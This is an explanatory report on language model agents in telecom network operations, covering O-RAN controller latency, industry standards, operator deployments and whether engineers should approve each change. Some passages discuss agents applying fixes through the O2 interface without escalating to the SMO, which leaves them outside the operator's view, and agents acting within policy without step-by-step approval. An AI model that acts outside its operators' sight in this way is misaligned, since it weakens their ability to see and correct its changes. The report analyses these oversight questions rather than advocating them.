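# Autonomous language model agents in telecommunications network operations and their failure risks

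## How mobile networks are run and where language model agents fit

Mobile operators run their networks with engineers and automation software, and some have started to add language model agents. A language model agent is software in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reads data, plans steps and calls tools to reach a goal. In a phone network, the goal might be to find the cause of a fault, retune a cluster of antennas or change a router's settings. Operators, equipment makers and researchers disagree about how much of this an agent should do before a person approves it. Much of the answer depends on which equipment the agent can reach and how quickly that equipment has to respond.

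### Radio, transport and core

A phone reaches the internet through three networks. The radio access network (RAN) consists of the antennas, base stations and software that connect phones to the operator. The transport network carries traffic from the base stations to the operator's data centres through fibre, microwave links and routers. The core network registers devices, connects calls and routes traffic. In 5G, the core is a set of separate programs. One handles registration and movement, another sets up data sessions, and a third forwards the data. Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks*, note that these programs already communicate through standard web interfaces, which an agent can use to access them.

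Radio capacity is scarce. A base station divides its channel into physical resource blocks, each 12 subcarriers wide, and a 100 MHz 5G channel typically has 273 blocks. A scheduler in the base station reassigns the blocks among phones every millisecond or faster. A network slice is a share of the network with its own performance guarantees. Operators often sell a slice to a single customer, such as a broadcaster. On the radio side, the operator can create a slice by reserving a minimum number of blocks for it or capping the number it may use.

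This sharing happens within frequencies that the operator already holds. National regulators assign spectrum between users, mostly through licences and auctions. In a few bands, an automated system makes the assignments. In the American 3.5 GHz band, for example, approved databases keep commercial users off channels that naval radar needs. An agent that moves resource blocks from one slice to another can slow down service for the operator's own customers, while an error in a spectrum assignment system can cause interference for other radio users. The O-RAN controllers described below manage sharing within the operator's own spectrum.

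### The operations centre and the ordinary change

Staff in a network operations centre watch the network around the clock. They work from telemetry (the measurements, alarms and logs that equipment and devices report) and from customer complaints, and they open a ticket for each incident. Most of them work on base stations only through software. Element management systems configure particular pieces of equipment, and the operations support systems (OSS) above them cover the whole network.

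Procedures for changing a configuration vary between operators, but they usually follow a long-established outline. An engineer files a request that names the equipment, the new settings, the expected effect and the steps for undoing the change. A colleague reviews the request, and a change board looks at the riskier ones. The engineer then waits for a maintenance window, usually at night. The engineer saves the current configuration, applies the new one to a few sites, compares the performance counters before and after, and extends the change to more sites if the counters have not worsened. Otherwise, the engineer reloads the saved configuration, which is called a rollback.

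Much network equipment also supports NETCONF, a standard protocol for managing devices, which has an optional safeguard for configuration changes. The device applies a change provisionally and returns to its old configuration unless it receives a confirming message within a set time, ten minutes by default. Rollback restores the settings, but it can't recover calls that dropped in the meantime.

An agent could take over drafting the request, reviewing it, applying the change or watching the counters, but only some of these tasks interact with the live network.

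### O-RAN's two controllers

For a long time, a base station was a closed product from one vendor, and the operator tuned it through that vendor's software. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry body formed in 2018, writes specifications for a more open design. *Understanding O-RAN* (Polese, Bonati and colleagues, 2022) describes this design, which splits the base station into three parts connected by open interfaces and lets outside controllers read its measurements and change its behaviour.

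The operator manages its radio access network (RAN) from the Service Management and Orchestration system (SMO). The SMO contains the non-real-time RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC), which runs control loops longer than one second. The near-real-time RIC sits closer to the base stations and runs loops of 10 milliseconds to one second. Both controllers host applications, called rApps on the non-real-time RIC and xApps on the near-real-time RIC. *Large-Scale AI in Telecom* (2025) lists energy saving and coverage planning as typical rApp tasks, and traffic steering as an xApp task.

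Three interfaces matter for what an agent can do:

- A1 carries policies from the slow controller to the fast one. Each policy has an identifier, a scope (a phone, a cell, a slice) and a statement of goals or resource limits.
- E2 connects the fast controller to the base stations. Measurements travel up and control commands travel down.
- O1 connects the SMO to the equipment it manages. Through O1 the SMO collects alarms and performance data, and it also pushes configurations and software files.

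An agent that can write to O1 can therefore affect much more of the network than one that can only issue A1 policies. The slow loop leaves time for checking, but its decisions also have wider effects. Polese and colleagues point out that decisions in the non-real-time RIC can influence thousands of devices, because that controller indirectly governs every component connected to the SMO.

One E2 procedure gives the near-real-time RIC a deadline for handover decisions. When a phone's signal from a neighbouring cell becomes stronger than the signal from its own, the base station can suspend the handover, ask the RIC which cell to use, and start a timer. If no answer arrives in time, the base station either continues the handover by itself or halts it, depending on its configuration.

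Control tasks that run on timescales under 10 milliseconds, such as scheduling and aiming radio beams, stay inside the base station. Researchers have proposed another type of application, the dApp, for these tasks, but as of early 2026 the O-RAN Alliance had not fully standardised the real-time loop, according to *Toward Autonomous O-RAN* (Navidan, Cheraghinia and colleagues, 2026).

### Why language models suit the slow loops

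A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes another pass through the model. Generating even a sentence this way is too slow for a scheduler that assigns resource blocks every millisecond. *Large Language Model-based Optimization for Wireless Communication* (2026) sorts radio tasks by how quickly they need answers. Scheduling and fast power control need them within about a millisecond, and slicing and traffic steering within tens of milliseconds to a second. Interpreting an operator's wishes or planning a deployment can take longer.

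In *Intent Interpretation at RIC Timescales*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed how long several models took to turn plain-language requests, such as "give emergency video priority around the stadium until the match ends", into A1 policies on a working software radio network. Median interpretation times ranged from 0.286 to 2.35 seconds. Sending the policy over A1 took under 20 milliseconds and the E2 command about 3 milliseconds, so the model caused nearly all the delay. Jev-1.13.0, a "decision model" that picks each value from a fixed list instead of composing text, finished within one second on 99.8% of calls. Of the language models reached over the internet, GLM-5.3-Flash finished within one second on 17.9% of calls and Qwen3.8-Flash on none.

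Li, Li and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, reanalysed these timings in a wider review, *SoK*. They show that a third hosted language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did respond within a second 99% of the time when choosing policies from a table of 57 cells. No model in that test, including the decision models, responded within 100 milliseconds. So some models can respond in "near real time", but only at the slow end of the range.

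Delays get longer as load increases. If requests arrive at a rate of λ per second, each occupies the model for S seconds on average, and the system can process c requests at once, then the load is ρ = λS/c. When ρ is above 1, the queue grows for as long as requests keep coming. In a test on a small transport network, decisions that took half a second met a 10-second deadline in all 300 trials when requests arrived one at a time. At about five requests per second with one processing slot, ρ was 2.5, no request met the deadline, and the median wait for a working result was 234 seconds. The test used a real queue but took the execution times after it from replayed measurements. Tests of this kind are rare. Of the 139 groups of papers in the review, 50 claimed that their system fitted a control loop or time budget, and four of those supported the claim with a matching measurement.

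In the RIC study's simulation of 21 cells, the hosted language models were slower than the fast decision model, but none of them clearly increased broken service guarantees at the baseline setting. The language model set the policy, while an ordinary numerical xApp kept tracking the radio conditions. Calling the language model every second to set priorities directly brought no clear benefit over this setup, and gave worse results in five of 28 comparisons. I would treat the first result with caution, because even perfect enforcement of each request changed the rate of broken guarantees by only about four percentage points, which left little room for a delay to have a visible effect.

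Some language models are fast enough for near-real-time control. *From Description to Detection* (2025) tested language models as xApps that spot denial-of-service attacks in signalling messages. A small one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, took 0.03 seconds on average, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, took 6.7 seconds. But labelling a message "attack" or "normal" requires almost no text generation and no planning. *EvoRIC* (2026) proposes a small, specially trained language model inside the near-real-time RIC, with a check on each action before it goes out over E2. Navidan and colleagues divide the work by speed, with a large language model in the slow controller, small ones in the fast controller, and non-language models, trained on radio signals, next to the antenna. If a radio-signal model misses its deadline, the base station discards the answer and uses its conventional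 scheduler.

### What an agent does

A model without tools can only advise. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes how the model lists the steps, a person carries them out one by one, and the model guesses at whatever it cannot see. An agent carries out the steps itself, working in a cycle. It reads the current state (a ticket, some alarms, a set of counters), plans a next step, calls a tool, reads the result, and checks whether it has reached the goal. If not, it repeats the cycle.

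Ameur and colleagues write the cycle as two lines:

aₜ ~ π(aₜ | oₜ, mₜ, G)

mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

Here oₜ is what the agent observes at step t, mₜ is its memory, G is the goal and aₜ is the action. The language model supplies π, which gives each possible action a probability, and U updates the memory afterwards. The sign "~" means the agent draws its action at random according to those probabilities. The same alarm can therefore lead to different actions on different occasions, which would count as a defect in a conventional script.

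The check at the end of the cycle is easy to do badly. An acknowledgement from a base station confirms only that it received a command, so a separate measurement is needed to show whether the customer's calls have stopped dropping.

Two protocols connect agents to the rest of the system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, links an agent to its tools. Each tool publishes its name and a description of the inputs it accepts, and the agent sends a request with the tool's name and input values. The latest version, which the project announced in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), replaces the continuous session between the two sides with self-contained requests and responses. MCP can check that a request has the right form, but not whether its values are sensible, such as whether 40 is the right number of resource blocks to ask for.

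Agent-to-Agent (A2A), a protocol Google announced in April 2025, connects agents to each other. An agent publishes a card listing its abilities, another agent sends it a task, and the task passes through defined stages until a result comes back. In a phone network, MCP is suited mainly to the slow controller and the management systems because its text-based messages add too much overhead for the fast control loops.

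### Older kinds of automation

Networks had plenty of automation before language models, and some of it also goes by the name of "agent".

Rule-based automation follows instructions that an engineer wrote in advance, such as restarting a process if an alarm lasts five minutes. Self-organising networks, which arrived with 4G, use more elaborate algorithms for set jobs, such as adding a missing neighbour to a cell's handover list or shifting phones away from a crowded cell. The inputs, outputs and method are all fixed. In reinforcement learning, software instead learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score and often in a simulator. The learned controller still maps measurements to settings for one kind of task, and it can be very fast. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) places such controllers at every level, including dApps that act in under 10 milliseconds.

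A language model agent takes a goal in ordinary words, chooses among tools, and puts together a sequence of steps that nobody scripted. Operators want this because their existing rules don't cover every problem. *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), published by the NGMN Alliance, an association of mobile operators, observes that when a problem falls outside those rules, staff have to reassess the situation and modify the workflow or write new scripts. An agent that chooses its own steps is also harder to test, because no one can list in advance every sequence it might produce. NGMN expects agents to work alongside the older automation and to call it as a tool.

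### Six levels of autonomy

Operators measure their progress on a scale from TM Forum, a telecoms industry association. In this report, an intent is a statement of the result an operator wants, such as a latency limit, without the steps to reach it. A closed loop is automation that measures, decides, acts and measures again without waiting for a person.

| Level | Name | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
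| 0 | Manual | People do everything; software helps them monitor |
| 1 | Assisted | Software runs repetitive tasks that people have set up |
| 2 | Partial | Closed loops run for some equipment under known conditions |
| 3 | Conditional | Software adapts to changes within one domain; people coordinate across domains and take major decisions |
| 4 | High | The network runs itself across domains within set policies; people handle exceptions |
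| 5 | Full | The network handles even unforeseen situations with little or no human involvement |

According to the NGMN Alliance, most operators are at Level 2 or 3 today and want to reach Level 4 over the next few years, starting with the most valuable tasks. The scale measures how much the network does by itself and does not require any particular technology, so an operator's claim to a given level is not evidence that it uses language models.

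The levels also change what people do. A human in the loop approves an action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches and steps in when needed. Nobody can approve a command that is due in 50 milliseconds, so in the fast loops a person can approve only the policy or the software that issues the commands. In the slow loops, it is possible for a person to approve each change.

### One fault, from ticket to repair

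NGMN's publication includes a fault management workflow that combines these pieces. It describes Level 4 as operators would like it to work, not a running system. If a business customer complains that video calls keep freezing at one office, a supervising agent that works across the whole network takes the ticket and divides the investigation between a radio agent and a core agent. The left and middle columns below follow NGMN's eight steps. The right-hand column is an inference from where the tools sit, since NGMN does not mark these points.

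| Step | What happens | Could an agent change the live network? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer's ticket starts the workflow | No |
| 2 | The supervising agent interprets the ticket and gives the radio agent a task | No, it only delegates |
| 3 | The radio agent passes work to a sub-agent | No, it only delegates |
| 4 | Radio sub-agents share information; agents call tools and digital twins | Yes, if a tool can write settings as well as read them |
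| 5 | The supervising agent brings in the core agent | No, it only delegates |
| 6 | The core agent passes work to a lower-level agent | Yes, if that agent has tools that can write |
| 7 | The supervising agent compares the findings and settles any conflict over the remedy | Yes, once it releases a repair for the other agents to carry out |
| 8 | Field engineers visit the site if necessary, with an AI assistant | People do the physical work; an agent may still adjust settings remotely |

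The digital twin in step 4 is a software model of the network on which an agent can test a change before making it. In NGMN's example, the radio agent diagnoses a possible fault in its own domain with limited confidence, so the supervising agent then queries the core agent. If the two agents identify different causes and propose incompatible remedies, the supervising agent has to choose between them.

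NGMN assigns the repair itself, which is not one of the eight steps, to the radio and core agents. They work out a remedy and execute it after a risk assessment. Low-risk actions can go ahead automatically, while high-risk ones involve a person in or on the loop. The risk assessment matters because it determines whether an engineer sees the change before it takes effect. The supervising agent then gathers the results and verifies that service has recovered.

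Agents can also change the network before anyone knows the cause of a fault. Telecom Infra Project's *Why SMO Must Evolve for the Agentic AI Era*, a summary of an industry white paper, describes agents that redirect traffic to protect customers while the diagnosis continues. In the office example, an agent might move the customer's calls to a neighbouring cell during step 4. The agents record each action, the reason for it and what changed in the network, so that they can undo the temporary measures in order once the fault is gone. The order matters because a later measure may depend on an earlier one.

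NGMN also describes a version without a ticket, in which the radio agent detects the fault itself and the workflow begins at step 3. Agents at this level call on the supervising agent when they cannot resolve a problem locally, which implies that they repair what they can without it. An engineer might then learn of both the fault and the repair from a log. NGMN adds that the operator remains accountable for every action an agent initiates.

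## What standards groups and operators plan, and what agents already do

The fault workflow at the end of the last section needs a radio agent, a core agent and a supervising agent that can direct both, and an operator may well buy them from three different suppliers. The agents then need shared rules for how they find each other, what each may request from the others and what the terms in their messages mean. Several industry bodies are working on parts of these rules, and their documents differ greatly in authority.

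A specification sets out exact messages, data formats and tests, so that two companies can build equipment separately and then connect it. It has no legal force of its own, but operators write specifications into purchase contracts and laboratories test products against them. A white paper presents an argument, and products are not tested against it.

| Body | What it has published that bears on agents | Does it bind suppliers? |
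|---|---|---|
| O-RAN Alliance | Specifications for the controllers and interfaces that agents would use; research reports and talks about agents | The specifications do; the reports and talks do not |
| 3GPP, which writes the 4G and 5G standards | Standards on autonomy levels and intents; studies of agents for 6G | The standards do; the studies do not |
| TM Forum | Guides to Level 4 and to a telecom version of A2A; an interface for exchanging intents | The guides do not; the interface does where a contract requires it |
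| AI-RAN Alliance | White papers, blueprints and demonstrations | No |
| GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association | A white paper of requirements | No |
| NGMN Alliance | A white paper with a list of gaps | No |

### O-RAN: specified controls, unspecified agents

O-RAN's working groups bundle their finished documents into a "train" three times a year. The technical steering committee approves the train, members get 60 days to review it for intellectual property claims, and then the board votes (O-RAN ALLIANCE's *Inside O-RAN specification development* (2026)). The July 2026 train came out in October with 66 new or updated documents, bringing the catalogue to 162 titles (O-RAN ALLIANCE's *News & Events* (2026)).

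The previous batch, listed in O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026), contains much that an agent could use. It includes the first specification of alarms on the O1 interface, which covers how equipment identifies an alarm and how the management system links related alarms, acknowledges them and clears them. An agent tracing a fault through equipment from several vendors needs that common format. The alliance also revised the data formats for training and deploying AI models in R1, the interface through which rApps reach the slow controller's services. New use cases cover recovery from failures. In one, the SMO brings up a standby distributed unit (the part of the base station that contains the scheduler) and activates cells on it.

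The documents define these functions but don't specify what kind of software calls them, so a language model agent or a fixed script could call any of them.

Two other items in the batch are studies of conflicts, one between A1 policies and the other between services on R1. They identify cases, evaluate possible solutions and make recommendations, but do not yet specify required behaviour.

The alliance has mostly just discussed agents specifically. After its Barcelona summit in March 2026, it listed distributed AI and AI agents among the problems still to solve, because they raise questions about where the computing should run and how the layers of the network interact. The same list, in O-RAN ALLIANCE's *AI-driven network intelligence is moving from experimentation to industrial-scale deployments!* (2026), calls for faster standardisation of O1 and its data models. An agent meant to configure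 every vendor's base stations depends on these standards.

In June the alliance's research group held a workshop on agents in 6G, and O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) published the abstracts. Ahmed ElSawaf of Nokia urged O-RAN to define how agents fit into the architecture before vendors do it separately. The worry is that an operator could be locked into a proprietary reasoning layer even though it can replace its radio units freely. Telecom Infra Project has sketched one possible arrangement, in which a planning agent within an evolved SMO turns the operator's intent into a plan, and specialised agents for the radio, transport, core and cloud domains coordinate the work.

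David Kypuros of Red Hat, a software company, described a more concrete case at the workshop. Base stations need closely synchronised clocks, and many receive the time over the network through the Precision Time Protocol. When timing drifts, the cause may lie in the radio software, the cloud platform beneath it or the hardware, which often come from different companies. According to Kypuros, agents linked through MCP have begun to diagnose these faults together while each vendor keeps its own knowledge private. Kypuros proposed that they also work together on repairs.

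In one of Kypuros's scenarios, a misconfigured background program on the server interferes with timing traffic. In another, the network card has an outdated driver. The agents would send the fix to the cloud platform through O2, O-RAN's interface for managing that platform, without escalating the problem to the SMO. An operator that relies on the SMO to see every change would then also have to monitor O2. Kypuros left open who governs the agents, how they test a repair in a digital twin beforehand, and how to score their confidence.

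The research group also publishes reports under the O-RAN name. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Research Report on Generative AI Use Cases and Requirements on 6G Network*, describe agents that take a request for a network slice in ordinary language, then create, configure, optimise and repair the slice without manual intervention. In another of the report's examples, the model only recommends actions. An operator types "improve network availability", and the model looks up equipment manuals and old trouble tickets, then suggests steps such as a good time for maintenance. The contributors come from China Mobile, Nokia, Lenovo and other organisations. A disclaimer on the second page states that the content does not reflect the alliance's views, so a supplier that cites the report as "O-RAN's plan for agents" is overstating its status.

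O-RAN's autumn 2025 PlugFest, a test event where 64 companies tried out equipment and software in 19 laboratories, featured an "autonomous network operation agent", according to a release carried by AAP. The organisers said that several scenarios from the event ran in live networks and that some were entering commercial use. These may not have included the agent, since the event also tested distributed antennas and coverage for high-speed trains.

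NGMN Alliance describes xApps and rApps as "specialised RAN agents" that O-RAN has already brought into live networks. But an rApp need not contain a language model, and many do ordinary numerical optimisation. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise agents in commercial O-RAN networks without having deployed a language model.

### The AI-RAN Alliance's three lines of work

SoftBank, Nvidia, Ericsson, Nokia, T-Mobile and six other founders launched the AI-RAN Alliance in Barcelona in 2024, and it now has more than 130 members. It runs a working group for each of three lines of work, which the AI-RAN Alliance set out in a white paper:

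- AI-for-RAN uses AI to improve the radio network itself, for example by sharing out radio resources, steering beams or predicting faults.
- AI-and-RAN puts radio software and unrelated AI jobs on the same computers, so that an operator can sell capacity the radio network isn't using. The group tests whether the radio service still meets its guarantees with other work running beside it.
- AI-on-RAN studies what AI applications such as video analytics, drones and factory vehicles need from a mobile network.

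Most of the first line does not involve language models. At the 2026 Mobile World Congress, for instance, SoftBank and Northeastern University showed a base station that switches between an AI method and a conventional method for estimating how the radio channel distorts a signal. A small machine learning model selects the method that suits live conditions.

The Agentic AI Task Group handles the work on language models. According to NGMN, its remit covers autonomous decisions, self-optimising operations, frameworks for coordinating agents, and intent-based management. For the same congress, SoftBank, Northeastern, the test equipment maker Keysight and zTouch built a demonstration in which an emergency robot sends back video. Language model agents adjust the number of physical resource blocks each slice receives and the power at which devices transmit. They prioritise the critical video while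 trying to save energy across the slices.

That is direct control, since a poor choice of either setting would immediately slow someone's service. A prepared demonstration shows that a model can access those settings and adjust them in a sensible direction, but it cannot give an error rate for a city with thousands of cells and many competing customers.

In its white paper, the alliance says it is not a standards organisation, though 3GPP and O-RAN may draw on its blueprints. SoftBank is also leading a new task group on commercialisation, to work out who would buy these systems and how the companies involved would share the value.

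### TM Forum's Level 4 and a common language for agents

TM Forum's influence comes mainly from its autonomy levels. The association has published a target architecture for Level 4, a collection of high-value scenarios, a method for evaluating a network's level and a paper on assessment and certification. Most of these are guides, and they have gained influence because other standards bodies adopted them. 3GPP included the definition of autonomous networks in its own management standards, and China's communications standards association made the levels national industry standards.

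Operators work toward the target one task at a time. The NGMN Alliance reports, for example, that fault management in core networks has generally reached Level 3. An operator that announces Level 4 for energy saving may still be at Level 2 or 3 for most other work.

Level 4 also depends on agents from different suppliers being able to communicate, so TM Forum is developing A2A-T, a telecom extension of the general Agent-to-Agent protocol. NGMN wants a telecom protocol to add structured ways to share an intent, negotiate over it and delegate parts of it, with predictable behaviour and agreed meanings.

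Agreeing on what terms mean is the hard part. Suppose a supervising agent asks two radio agents for the share of dropped calls in their areas. One counts only calls that failed because the signal was lost, while the other also counts calls that failed during handover. Both replies are valid and correct, but if the supervising agent compares them directly, it will direct repairs to the wrong place. NGMN reports that even the information models of 3GPP and TM Forum can differ in naming and scope, and vendors add their own closed models.

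More than one group is also working on protocols for communication between agents. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages shared software projects, hosts A2A and a separate project, AGNTCY, which covers how agents discover each other, exchange messages securely and prove their identity. In June 2026 the IETF, which sets the internet's technical standards, approved an exploratory session on agent communication that may lead to a working group. NGMN calls A2A-T promising but notes that yet another variant of A2A might be controversial. TM Forum built A2A-T with A2A's own extension mechanism, so the two may stay compatible.

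### What GSMA and NGMN find missing

GSMA, which published its requirements in February 2026, argues that developers designed most agent software for general office and internet work, where a slow or repeated request does little harm. Telecom agents deal with physical equipment, strict timing and regulation, and a typical job involves several agents at once, spread across phones, networks and outside services. According to GSMA's summary of its *AI Agents and Agentic Protocols for Telecom Networks Whitepaper* (2026), existing tools fall short on coordination at scale, real-time operation, consistent meaning, reliability and working across vendors.

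In response, GSMA sets out requirements for governance, security, and how agents plan within stated limits, among other things. For example, communication between agents should take account of the quality of service each exchange needs, and service should continue without interruption while agents work. NGMN considers the paper very valuable but observes that it does not provide specifications that anyone could build to. GSMA's *Agentic AI in Telecom* describes two follow-up tasks for which GSMA has since set up groups. One is to design an architecture for a marketplace where operators could obtain telecom agents as a service, and the other is to write a playbook for analysing threats to such agents.

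NGMN's August 2026 paper lists twelve gaps. Several concern the shared language just described. Another is that there is little standardisation of how one agent passes context to another, so agents in different domains may work against each other. There is also no adequate vendor-neutral layer to translate each manufacturer's alarms, counters and settings into terms any agent could use.

Existing frameworks also lack a standard way for an agent to prove its identity and show what it is allowed to do across domains. They give little guidance on how an engineer should receive an escalation, check an agent's decision, override it or adjust it while the network is running. Without that guidance, each operator may invent its own procedure, and NGMN warns that safety practices would then be inconsistent. The safeguards NGMN proposes in response relate to how work is divided between models and conventional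 software.

Operators also have no standard method for deciding how many agents a network needs, and little help in controlling what they spend on tokens. Both gaps affect safety, because a second agent that checks the first one's plan adds tokens and delay to every change, which gives an operator under pressure to cut costs a reason to leave it out. NGMN also finds no detailed framework for onboarding, certifying and testing agents, and no standard low-code method for network experts to build agent workflows.

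NGMN calls all of these gaps "potential or perceived" and accepts that others may already have closed some of them. Its emphasis on interoperability isn't surprising, because its members are operators, who benefit when open standards make suppliers easier to replace. In the summer of 2026, NGMN still regarded trials as the norm. It expected the industry to move over the next few years from isolated proofs of concept to working deployments in selected domains, beginning with systems that recommend actions under supervision.

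### Three kinds of plan for spectrum

"AI for spectrum" can refer to at least three different activities, with different consequences if the software gets it wrong.

The most developed use is sharing out capacity within the operator's own channels. SoftBank's demonstration does this with a language model. O-RAN's July documents add a form of traffic steering that accounts for how efficiently each phone would use the spectrum, which an ordinary xApp can handle. For faster decisions, the equipment supplier Radisys pointed to E3, a recent O-RAN interface, in an abstract for the same June event. Through E3, dApps running beside the base station could allocate spectrum dynamically, though language models are too slow for the fastest of these decisions.

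Operators also switch radio equipment off to save power. A carrier is one channel on which a cell transmits, and a busy site may use several. At three in the morning one may be enough. O-RAN has specified controls for this at several levels:

1. An A1 policy from the slow controller sets an energy-saving goal. The July version of this policy type adds an attribute for external power.
2. Over E2, the fast controller configures the cells. The latest version extends the energy-saving policy to a low-power state called "deep hibernate".
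3. A command on the link between the distributed unit and the radio unit disables or enables individual antenna elements for both sending and receiving.

A language model agent would most naturally work at the first step, turning an instruction such as "cut power use in the business district overnight, but keep the hospital covered" into a policy. Mistakes at that step affect the later ones. If the agent overlooks the hospital, the policy will still be valid, and the fast controller and the radio unit will carry it out correctly and leave a gap in coverage.

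The third activity is spectrum sharing. *Evolution of O-RAN Near-RT RIC toward 6G* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a future fast controller coordinate ground networks and satellites so they can share spectrum dynamically. This is again a research report that doesn't represent O-RAN's view, and its subject is coordination by a controller rather than by agents. The AI-RAN Alliance lists spectrum sensing and sharing among its use cases but does not assign them to agents.

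A talk from China Mobile's Zijin Institute at the June workshop covered negotiation between agents. Its abstract describes "agentic communication", in which an agent in the phone and an agent in the network discover each other, negotiate goals, request resources and manage service quality. The negotiation would be between an operator and its customer, over capacity the operator already controls.

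Extending that to bands that a regulator shares among several users would be a much larger step. In the US 3.5 GHz band, two operators' agents could agree on how to divide the permitted channels, but their agreement could not open a channel that the database had closed to protect naval radar.

### What operators run today

*AI-RAN and Agentic AI get real* (June 2026), an IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog article researched with an AI search tool, reported a shift from isolated pilots to "production-grade AI operations" in live networks. This seems to contradict NGMN's forecast from two months later, but much of the difference disappears when AI in general is separated from agents built on language models.

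| Operator | Task | Language model? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile US | Restoring service after a storm | No, a self-organising network | Live |
| Vodafone | Spotting problems in network telemetry | Unclear | Live data |
| AT&T, BT, Verizon | Helping staff find answers or summarise cases | Yes | Live, as an aid to people |
| Deutsche Telekom | Finding and correcting radio problems | Yes | Entering operation, by the company's account |
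| China Mobile | Multi-step network tasks shared among agents | Probably | Entering operation, by the company's account |
| Orange | Acting on the radio network from a new SMO | Planned | Choice of supplier due in early 2027 |

In *Scaling Telco AI from Ambition to Reality*, GSMA cites figures from its research arm showing that only 16% of telecom AI deployments target network uses, although networks account for 34% of operating costs. GSMA says this is because general models lack training on telecom data and struggle with the language and architecture of networks. The other deployments are concentrated in customer service and internal business functions. AT&T has had a general assistant for employees, Ask AT&T, since 2023. Verizon gives its customer service staff an assistant built on Google's Gemini models, and BT has used generative tools from the software company ServiceNow to summarise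 cases for its support teams. In these roles, the model writes text for a person to read, and a mistake reaches the network only if the person acts on it.

#### T-Mobile's storm recovery

The best-known example of a network repairing itself comes from T-Mobile US and involves no language model. After a storm in January 2026, the company credited its self-organising network with much of the recovery. Such software can compensate for a failed site by changing the power or antenna tilt of neighbouring sites, without an engineer approving each adjustment.

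Restoration percentages for such events need careful reading because a small difference between them can mean a large difference in how much service is still out. Suppose an operator reports 99% of service restored after eight hours, and a second account gives 95%. The share still out is 1% in the first and 5% in the second, a fivefold difference. The people in that remaining share are the worst affected because they have been without service longest. The two figures could differ because of what was counted or when timing began.

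A restoration percentage also doesn't show how much the software contributed, because some sites recover by themselves and others recover when mains power returns or crews bring generators. Measuring the software's effect would require a comparable storm or area without it. The episode suggests that a large operator lets software change radio settings unsupervised in an emergency. But engineers fixed that software's inputs, outputs and methods in advance, so its record doesn't show whether an agent that chooses its own steps would be reliable.

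#### Live AI that is not an agent

NGMN says intent-driven closed loops are already widely available in radio networks, through the SMO, the controllers and their apps. Equipment makers are also adding machine learning to the base station. Ericsson began selling an AI software subscription on June 11, 2026, and claims up to 20% higher download throughput and up to 10% better use of spectrum across more than 15 live deployments, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. These are the seller's own figures for its best results. The software runs on the processors already in the base stations, and nothing in the blog's description requires a language model.

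Vodafone's work with Wind River, a supplier of cloud software, comes closer to what an agent would need. Converge Digest reports that the two companies feed telemetry from the live network into AI models to detect problems earlier, and it takes the volume of live data as a sign that such systems are moving beyond laboratory trials. Older kinds of machine learning are good at finding anomalies in telemetry, so the task doesn't imply that the companies use a language model. Detection also doesn't change the network, so a false alarm just takes up some of an engineer's time.

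Vodafone has broader ambitions. In June 2026 it worked with Google Cloud and TM Forum to publish an implementation guide for self-optimising networks, which NGMN cites.

#### Language model agents entering operation

Deutsche Telekom has gone further than most in applying language models to the radio network. It worked with Google Cloud to develop RAN Guardian, which uses Gemini models to monitor the network, identify problems and help correct them. Analysys Mason's *Operators will progress from GenAI-based agents to agentic AI systems* cites it as an example of several agents working together on complex tasks. The consultancy also lists China Mobile and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE among companies that "claim to be operationalising" such systems.

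These claims are the companies' descriptions of their own products, and putting a system into operation can mean anything from advising one team of engineers to changing settings across a country. Analysys Mason expects that people will still have to validate some of the agents' decisions before execution. How far an agent can act alone therefore depends on which decisions the operator requires people to validate, and this could differ greatly between two operators with the same software.

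Orange is seeking a supplier for a service management and orchestration (SMO) platform that would cover radio equipment from several vendors. It expects to choose one in the first quarter of 2027, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Orange’s OpenTech 2026 Highlights the AI-RAN Silicon Divide and TCO Reality Check*. Laurent Leboucher of Orange confirmed the tender. Orange intends the platform to be one of the main places it runs agents that act on the network themselves, rather than following a more cautious design in which agents only recommend actions.

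The plan fits the limits on speed described earlier, since Orange would start with the slow, non-real-time loops and would not have to wait for new base station hardware. However, the agents would run in a system that can reconfigure an operator's whole radio network, and the tender is running while O-RAN still considers agents an unsolved problem. Unless the standards are ready first, Orange and its supplier will have to decide in their own contract and configuration what the agents may change and who can stop them.

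## Should an engineer approve each change?

Operators and suppliers disagree about whether a person should be able to stop an agent before it acts or only afterwards. Hardly anyone in the industry proposes agents without limits or wants an engineer to confirm every antenna adjustment. The dispute is over mid-sized changes, such as rerouting a business district's traffic or reconfiguring a few dozen base stations. One side would let an agent make such a change if it falls within a policy that people wrote beforehand. The other would have the agent prepare the change and wait for an engineer to approve it.

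### The case for acting within policy

TM Forum's Level 4 reflects the first view, with people setting the policies and handling the exceptions while the network does the rest. According to the NGMN Alliance, operators want this because existing automation mostly works within one domain. When a fault crosses from the radio network into the core, specialists from several teams have to compare their findings by hand, and the customer's service can fail even when each domain meets its own targets. NGMN also lists approval as a cause of slow repair, because human oversight of major decisions "adds delay".

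Ericsson's white paper *Networks that reason and act* (July 2026) proposes that people control agents by stating goals, priorities and boundaries, which Ericsson says would give operators confidence "without requiring step-by-step supervision". Ericsson also says agents can handle situations with many variables better than older policy-based automation and, in many cases, better than human operators under pressure. It gives no measurements to support the comparison with people, and it sells the kind of product it describes, including optimisation rApps to which it is adding agents.

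Ericsson's proposal keeps engineers involved. In its example of repairing a radio fault, agents carry out some of the planned actions and pass others to engineers, depending on the operator's policy. Agents are also supposed to request help when a situation exceeds their abilities. This safeguard depends on agents recognising their own limits, so it is unlikely to work when an agent confidently misreads a fault. Ericsson sees potential to automate the resolution of up to 70% of routine incidents, which would leave engineers with at least 30% of the routine incidents and all the unusual ones.

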